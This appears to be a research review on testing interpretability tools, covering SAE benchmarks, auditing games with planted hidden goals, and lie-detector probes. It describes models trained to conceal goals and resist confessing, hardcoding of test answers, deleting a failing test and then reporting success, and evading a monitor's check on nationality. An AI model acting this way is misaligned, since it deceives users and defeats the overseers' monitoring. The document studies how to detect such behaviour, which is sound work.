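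Each feature moved several concepts by itself. This was not due to interference between features, since steering with two at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Steering with a feature that responds only to texts about wrongdoing could therefore still change a model's tone or its view of the facts. Researchers would notice this only if they also measured tone and factual beliefs.

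### Artificial activations for sparse autoencoders

To test whether SAEs find the right features, researchers can leave out the language model entirely and generate activations from features of their own choosing. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which most SAE designs failed, each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum

*x* = Σ *b*ᵢ *c*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

over 3,200 random directions *f*ᵢ. The switch *b*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ sets its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The researchers told the SAEs how many features existed and how many were active on average, which nobody knows for a real model.

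In the simplest version, every feature was active equally often. Three of the four designs reproduced about 67 percent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider a fairly good result, but one of the three had learned a direction close to the true one for only 3 of the 3,200 features. A design can reproduce activations without learning the true directions because so many directions share so few dimensions that different sets of 20 can add up to nearly the same activation. TopK, the design that did recover the true directions, allows only a fixed number of active features per activation, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

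When some features were much more common than others, all four designs found mainly the common ones. Concepts that a model uses rarely would be the hardest to recover, and these may include some of the most interesting features related to morality or deception. TopK showed no special advantage on activations from a real language model.

Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs as controls on real models. In one of them, the learned directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting points. In an activation space of 2,304 dimensions, this makes finding a given true feature practically impossible. The researchers put the probability below 1 in 10³¹⁵, even with 73,728 directions. Yet other language models could describe the features of this SAE almost as well as those of a fully trained one. The descriptions from the partly random SAEs included "words expressing kindness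 and positive traits of individuals". A researcher who found a feature with this label in an ordinary SAE might conclude that the model has a concept of kindness.

The random versions' performance varied by test, and the published comparison uses whichever version did best on each. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored about 0.56 on editing facts in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. Over all comparisons, trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 cases on editing and 21 of 30 on probing, so training does seem to help.

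Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features that were independent of each other, whereas those in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, are correlated. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features are arranged in trees, so one for "golden retriever", for example, could be active only when the one for "dog" is. The SAEs have room for only 4,096 features, to mimic the situation in a real model, which probably has more features than any SAE can hold.

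No SAE design fully recovered the true features. The researchers measured how well each SAE feature detected its closest true feature with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88, while probes trained with labels scored 0.974 on the same data. A probe was the better tool for someone who knows which concept to look for and has correct labels.

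SynthSAEBench reproduces patterns seen in real language models, including how SAE designs compare, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that their results carry over. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for real models, despite reconstructing activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations best but learn poor features in both settings.

This agreement is encouraging, but it is not a full validation. Korznikov and colleagues also ran four designs on SynthSAEBench, with their own settings and a different measure of recovery, and Matryoshka came last. The ranking evidently depends on choices that the benchmark does not fix. For real models, nobody knows the true features, so the comparison depends on whether SAEBench scores can be trusted.

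### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the SAEBench measures. He built artificial versions of three kinds of measure using the features of SynthSAEBench. He then scored 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" that contained the true directions and activated each feature exactly when it should. A sound measure should rank better SAEs higher and put the oracle at or near the top.

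One measure, spurious correlation removal, is meant to show whether an SAE can separate two concepts that occur together. In the version for real text, a researcher trains a probe for professions on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the SAE features most associated with gender and checks how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of ten deleted features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect oracle. When Chanin deleted 500 features, the correlation between the score and the SAE's true quality was −0.64, so worse SAEs tended to score higher.

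This failure is especially unfortunate for research on values, because a test of this kind would be useful for showing that an SAE separates wrongness from harm, and the existing one can penalise a perfect separation. A second measure, which checks whether deleting features damages one probe more than related ones, did not correlate with true quality at its standard setting.

Sparse probing, which measures how well a probe can identify a concept from just a few SAE features, did much better. Its correlation with the true quality of the learned directions was between 0.48 and 0.87 when at least part of the target was among the features the SAE had room to learn. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. On one version of the task, nearly all of them scored above 99 percent accuracy, although their true quality varied considerably. Since Matryoshka SAEs also do well at probing on real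 models, the sparse probing result gives some support to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's case for transfer.

Chanin could not check the remaining two measures in this way. One tests whether a language model can describe a feature in words and predict when it will be active. The other tests whether editing features changes particular facts a model states, such as which country a city is in. Both require features with a meaning in ordinary language, which artificial features lack. Researchers looking for a feature for deception or fairness usually begin with descriptions in words, so the first measure is closest to their practice, but nobody has checked it against known features.

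### How far more realism would help

The builders of these tests treat them as a minimum standard for interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer SynthSAEBench as the same kind of test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The tiny gradients in InterpBench suggest that a built network can be harder for some methods to analyze than an ordinary one. Passing a test on a built network shows only that a method can recover the kind of structure the network's builders chose, in a system of about that size and under the interventions they tried.

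More realistic systems would widen that range. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks that contain many circuits at once, as language models presumably do. But builders can copy only the properties of real networks that someone has discovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that there may be "unknown unknowns". For a moral concept, builders would also have to guess whether models store it as one direction, as several, or in no unified form.

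Nobody has had to make that guess so far, because none of these tests includes a moral concept, a preference or an intention. The closest is sentiment, in the sentences used by Mueller, Lee and colleagues. A sentence counts as positive if the grammar generated it as positive, so no one has to judge whether its praise is deserved.

A programmer could write a rule that labels an act "wrong" whenever someone breaks a promise, and compile it into a network. A method that found the rule would have recovered what the programmer put in. If someone broke a promise because they stopped to help a stranded driver, the network would still output "wrong", and people would still disagree about whether the act was wrong. The test has a known answer only because the programmer's definition sets that disagreement aside.

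Such a network could still be worth building. Suppose it contained one rule for broken promises and another for harm, and the two agreed on 90 percent of the training texts. A researcher could fit a probe for the first rule, then use the other 10 percent, where the rules disagree, to check which one the probe had learned. The test would not show which acts are wrong, but a method that confused two rules with known definitions could hardly be trusted to separate wrongness from harm in a language model.

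## Tests on planted goals, and on behaviour nobody planted

Networks compiled from a program are much tidier than language models. Researchers who want a known answer inside an ordinary language model use model organisms, often in an auditing game, where one group plants a hidden goal and another tries to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Three of four human teams found the goal, and SAE features were among the clues. This is good evidence that SAE features can help people find a goal they did not know about, but the game tested only one goal in one model, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer.

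### Fifty-six models that do not confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start every game afresh. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these involve values. One version places a high priority on animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third expresses scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up.

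The researchers made 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. They trained half of the models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that had shown the behaviour in tests, and then told Llama that it was PRISM-4. To teach discretion, they either trained the model on discreet answers or used KTO, a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

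The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. White-box tools read or change activations, while black-box tools use only the model's text. At the end, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of games. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. All three were black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the model being tested, such as fragments of raw text to continue or conversations in which it had to write the user's next message.

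The value of white-box tools depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents and then on discreet answers, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models trained with KTO, agents did almost 4 points worse with the tools. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in a real model would not know which of these training methods, if any, resembles the one used on that model.

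In some cases a white-box tool clearly helped. By chatting with one model, the agent found its opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 games. With an SAE, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, but also in 15 of 16 with a black-box tool that forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words.

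Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often did not help the agent. One model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Such a failure could be the fault of the tool or its user, and it is hard to tell which.

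Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. This is especially worrying for research on intent, because a researcher who did not know what had been planted might have believed them. The benchmark's main score would not show this kind of error directly, because nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the tenth is right.

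### When asking the model is enough

An interpretability tool can also get credit for something the model would have said anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 versions of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, regardless of the other seven facts in the prompt.

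Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully and some learned to give no explanation. Others confidently described a false rule based on entirely different facts. An agent then saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict new ones.

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new prompt provide. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. Even when *I* is above zero, a tool may not help, because an agent may fail to use the information.

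The experiments matched this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. The gradient-based methods tended to pick out the facts that drove the decision. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them.

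A model with a hidden goal might well give false explanations, so these are the conditions that matter for auditing. The gains under them were small, even though the rule was simple and the prompt named every relevant fact.

### One preference for Italian food, planted in several ways

AuditBench varied the training recipe, but its models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviour, and a stronger behaviour may be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for strength in their study, which reported that detection depends on how trainers plant a behaviour. They used three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

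The researchers planted each behaviour by seven methods. Six of them further trained a finished model, using example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The researchers used each of these three kinds of training with and without an equal amount of unrelated material.

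The seventh method builds the behaviour into the model's original training. All the training data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, is public, so the researchers could repeat its DPO stage with part of the data changed. For the food preference, they rewrote existing answers so that the preferred ones favoured Italian dishes. This is closer to how a real model might pick up such a preference, from a slant in data that also teaches it many other things.

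With repeats on a second model, Gemma-3-1B, and some further variations, this produced 61 models. The researchers then used these models, and others only instructed to show the behaviour, to train 96 more by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from a teacher's answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because models with the same base can pass on traits through hidden signals in seemingly unrelated text.

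Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. On new prompts, nearly all directly trained versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the version with integrated training. The behaviours appeared where they should not in only 0.14 percent of responses on average.

They tested activation oracles and three other methods:

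- Steering added the average change in activations that training had caused, to see whether the behaviour became obvious.
- The logit lens translated activations from a middle layer directly into the words they would make the model predict.
- The Jacobian lens did the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

In the main tests, all four compared the model with the one it had been trained from. The prompts for the oracles and steering were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

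The results for activation oracles show how much the training method mattered:

| How the model got its behaviour | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
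| Distillation from a teacher given DPO after its original training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

The model with integrated training was also among the hardest to read by steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Submarine models trained on newly generated text were harder to read than those trained on existing text, even though the planted behaviour was equally strong in both. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, the only ones where the researchers tested this.

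### Why realistic training can hide a behaviour

Training a finished model only on text about Italian food probably does more than make it prefer Italian food, because the subject and style of the text can shift its activations on all kinds of prompts, including prompts about tax law. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who often uncovered a planted behaviour just by amplifying this general shift. A tool that detects the shift finds traces of the training, which may not be the mechanism that makes the model choose Italian food.

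Integrated training leaves fewer such leftovers because the altered answers are part of a broad set of data. Comparing the model with its earlier version also picks up everything else the model learned in that stage. For distillation, Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student is trained only on the teacher's normal answers, which show the preference without the odd style of the original training text. This would explain why two models can recommend Italian food equally often and still differ greatly in how easily a tool detects the preference.

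Mixing in unrelated material made the behaviour harder for oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four, so dilution alone doesn't explain the results.

These experiments studied harmless behaviours in models with only about a billion parameters, so we cannot infer from them how often the tools would miss a dangerous goal in a large model. But they make high scores on conventional model organisms hard to interpret. The tools also generally worked better when they could compare a model with its predecessor, and many of the most capable real models have no suitable predecessor.

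### What makes a planted behaviour realistic

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a model with a planted behaviour. The model should show the behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise. It should keep the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from. Its reasoning and activations should look natural. To measure naturalness, they test whether a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and whether the change in its activations on ordinary web text reveals the behaviour.

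By these standards, some earlier test models were badly damaged. For 80 of the Pando models, the average score for chat quality was 86 percent of the original model's. The score for natural reasoning was only 47 percent, meaning a judge could identify their reasoning about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Wang and colleagues retrained these models with DPO on the same hidden rules and largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to the models rather than the tool.

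They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study. The logit lens revealed more about a model's planted behaviour when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Realism therefore doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find. Integrated training hid the behaviour from oracles and steering, but preserving the model's abilities seems to help the logit lens.

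Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses to Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias when a model had kept more of its medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias when a model had kept more of its chat quality. These are only correlations, and a researcher could not use them to predict how visible a new behaviour would be.

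For more realistic models, the authors recommend DPO, no added chat data, and a final step that moves the weights partway back towards the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(trained)

In one model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as without this step, but it fell below the researchers' threshold at *q* = 0.6.

If a planted goal is meant to represent a real one, it should also be stable. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had a judge group the answers into incompatible positions. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfectly consistent. Models trained on narrow misbehaviour were less consistent, and the worst held about 2.5. One of them, trained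 to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, often described as adopting the persona of Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was.

The two least consistent models had also become much worse at school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of the result. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in the models to which they added harmless data, but Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made a model's reasoning look less natural. Apparently, adding data can make a model more realistic in one way and less realistic in another.

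Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the models with planted behaviours that it tested also became less consistent in choosing between outcomes. Some of them leaked their training text. Among Qwen 14B versions of the AuditBench models trained on documents, 15.2 percent of completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although no prompt had mentioned either. An AuditBench developer replied in the comments that the core results came from the Llama models and that an unusual training format probably explained the Qwen models' broken reasoning. That reply does not explain the leaks. Leaks could make a hidden behaviour easier to find than if the model had acquired it naturally.

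### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planting a behaviour can change what tools find, so one alternative is to study behaviour that a model already has. But nobody knows what causes that behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour, which they can check.

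Their pipeline, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigating model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

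In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described code containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by *max*, rounds down, and adds *min*. For the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's description gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to *a* and *b*, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

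Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects as ground truth, because such explanations can be partly wrong or miss other causes. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they leave out cases in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. The false claims are also plausible, since each was a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

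The researchers then gave another AI agent the conversation and a claim, and asked it how likely the claim was to be true. In some conditions, the agent could call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

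| Information given to the agent | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. Tests on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, gave the same result. More tool calls did not help, nor did an overnight search by another AI model for better prompts and settings. The researchers had little reason to want this outcome, since several had helped develop both activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders.

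### Why the tools did not help

The agents did sometimes use what the tools showed. When asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text. An agent had to judge the claim that Gemma would stop recommending MiniLM if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from models that cannot. The agent therefore lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 50 to 25 percent, and the claim turned out to be false.

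In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, though it had leaned towards the right answer without the descriptions.

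The tools' outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's outputs contained an explicit causal link for only 3 (0.6 percent). They contained at least one weaker hint for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

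Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt, which an auditor can look for. For example, a model's secret word may appear in its activations although nobody has mentioned it. The causes of natural behaviour in CHIVE are usually in the prompt, like the names *max* and *min*. An auditor can already see them, but needs to know which of the many things in the prompt caused the behaviour.

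This result is strong evidence against using these tools to predict the effects of edits, but weaker evidence about their other uses. The agents could only read activations, not patch them or steer the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Methods that intervene might therefore reveal causes that these three tools miss. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

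Prediction is also only a proxy for usefulness. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and count the mistakes without an interpretability tool. The tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as finding out whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested influenced its answer. Failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones, though a tool that cannot explain an arithmetic mistake might still detect a suspicion.

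Defenders of these tools often argue that they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. The SAE that led an agent to ask about AI regulation is an example, but it came from a model with a planted goal. For natural behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues checked four cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested a cause. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause the tool had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. This suggests that the tool was rarely necessary, although people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

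### Predicting moral judgements without a moral answer key

Prediction tests suit value-laden questions because researchers can score them without knowing which moral judgement is right. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *ALMANACS*, before the present tools existed. They asked two small language models yes-or-no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas, power-seeking and self-preservation, chosen because they had no objective answers. GPT-4 then tried to predict the models' answers to new questions, with or without explanations produced by four methods. Averaged over all topics, none of the methods improved GPT-4's predictions.

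Karvonen and colleagues used the same approach on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They added a sentence in which the user gave an opinion, such as being "pretty sure" that the poster was not at fault. They then sampled answers with and without this sentence, which let them measure whether it changed the model's verdict without deciding for themselves who was at fault.

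They also trained Qwen3-8B on CHIVE claims about itself, without using any of these posts. Before this training, it always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it correctly predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered, and wrongly predicted one in 9 percent of those where it had not. But in a separate test on CHIVE claims, a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so this does not seem to be introspection.

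Researchers can use this kind of test to find out what a model's moral verdict depends on, for example whether it follows the user's opinion. To distinguish wrongness from its correlates, they would still need prompts in which one is present without the other.

### What a planted preference can stand in for

The term "model organism" is borrowed from biology and is slightly misleading for these experiments. As *on model organisms 1* points out, biologists find their model organisms in the wild and distinguish them from knockouts, animals in which they have disabled a particular gene. A model trained to like Italian food is more like a knockout. It can show whether a tool detects a known change, but not what such a preference looks like when it develops on its own.

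Planted preferences are useful within this limit. If a tool cannot find a preference for Italian food that a model shows whenever food comes up, a researcher has little reason to trust the tool when it finds no hidden goal. Planted preferences also allow fair comparisons between tools, provided that the models are trained by several methods and show equally strong behaviours.

Researchers can check in more than one way whether training gave a model the intended preference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular authority, such as the grader that scores their answers. The model trained to favour the grader named it in 99 percent of its answers to direct questions. The researchers then tested all the models in new scenarios where authorities conflicted, and the models' choices largely matched their training. Agreement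 between statements and choices is better evidence than either alone, but the scenarios came from the same source as the training data, so the results do not show that the preference extends to unfamiliar situations.

Trainers know for certain only what they trained and how the model behaved when they tested it. The food model's training encouraged answers that favour Italian dishes. That training doesn't settle whether the model would give up anything to recommend them, or whether it would still favour them after hearing counterarguments. It is also an open question whether a trained-in behaviour counts as a preference or an intention at all. A tool that correctly reports "this model favours Italian food" has found the planted pattern, but the test doesn't assess the tool on these further questions.

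A planted preference also cannot show how often a tool would report a preference that is not there. Measuring that requires models without the preference, and researchers can be confident of its absence only for fairly specific behaviours. A model with nothing planted in it probably has no fixation on submarines, but nobody can certify that it has no preference between helping a scientist and helping an advertiser. Some methods also require researchers to know what to look for. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and its rates of missed cases and false alarms are still unknown.

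If a tool indicates that an ordinary model would rather help the scientist, researchers have no training file to check this against. They can still swap the two requests, change their wording, and count how often the model chooses each one.

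## Probes for deception and intent

Deception, unlike preferences, can be partly checked against known answers. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to repair a program, and the agent reports that all tests pass when one still fails. Anyone can run the tests and see that the report is false. But there is no record of whether the agent misread the log, followed an instruction to sound positive, or wanted the user to stop checking.

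### Falsehood, lying and strategic deception

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying: making a false statement while believing it to be false. In everyday speech, lying usually also requires an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

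| What the agent says | False? | Believed false? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass", after misreading the log | Yes | No | No |
| "All tests pass", because its instructions require a positive report | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| "All tests pass", so that the user approves the repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Every test in the folder passes", after deleting the failing one to win approval | No | No | Yes |

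Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect detector of false statements would miss these cases.

### From truth probes to deception probes

The first lie detectors for language models were designed to detect whether statements were true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations from true and false statements. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that later picked up Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of film reviews. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both approaches in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of statements from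 their own training data. Such a probe may score both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, which suggests that it responds to something about Paris and France rather than to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, these methods are unlikely to work even if models have beliefs. True sentences are more widely believed than false ones and more likely to appear in an encyclopaedia, so a probe that picks up one of these properties will look like a truth probe on ordinary facts. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of their work, they reject several arguments that models cannot have beliefs, and they treat the question as an empirical one.

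Levy (2024) pointed out in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* that researchers often missed such failures because they tested a detector on data close to its training data. The detector Levy examined, of the kind Zou and colleagues had built, caught most lies but also responded to much else. It seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention behind a false statement rather than the falsehood itself. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement in both cases. They trained a probe to identify from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the activations for the last five word pieces, so the probe's input might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the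 sentence true or false. Since this kept the probe from relying on falsehoods, it could succeed by detecting either an intention to deceive or the fact that the model was playing a deceptive person.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

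### Why the labels are in doubt

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They describe three reasons an answer that looks deceptive may not be strategic deception.

Behaviour that misleads someone may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. If it does, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

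A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without representing the monitor.

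The answer may also be role-play. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as in a novel. MASK would label this reply dishonest, even though writing lines for a lying character isn't deception. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how plausible such prompts were, and the larger and newer models generally rated most of the prompts as implausible. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher.

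Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Many datasets infer a belief from what the model says elsewhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in Liars' Bench, for example, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This assumes the model's belief is the same in both contexts. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim without strong evidence or manipulative prompts. By contrast, models playing MASK characters almost always returned to their real identity when told to stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect either. So when Gemini has been told that it is Qwen and says "I am Qwen", it may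 be making an honest mistake.

These problems all arise because it is hard to infer a language model's beliefs from its behavior. People infer beliefs from actions and desires. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food in it. Smith and colleagues note that this inference works because we know roughly what animals want. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are further statements. If it contradicts itself, it has done nothing else that shows which statement it believes.

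### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

**Detecting known falsehoods.** Researchers could ignore motives and look for statements that the model believes to be false, which are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But versions of all three problems remain. A model may have learned a wrong answer as a reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and the model's beliefs still change with the prompt. Such a detector would also miss Berger's misleading truths, although Smith and colleagues suggest that it would catch all strategic deception because deceiving requires the ability to state known falsehoods. They also suggest asking follow-up questions and running the detector on the answers, which would help with misleading truths. For example, an agent that deleted a test might truthfully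 say "every test in the folder passes", but if the user asks whether it deleted a test, it has to admit this, lie or evade the question.

**Labels from written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, researchers can label the answer deceptive with little dispute. But researchers who rely on this source will label all unwritten deception as honest, so they cannot tell whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model writes out. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

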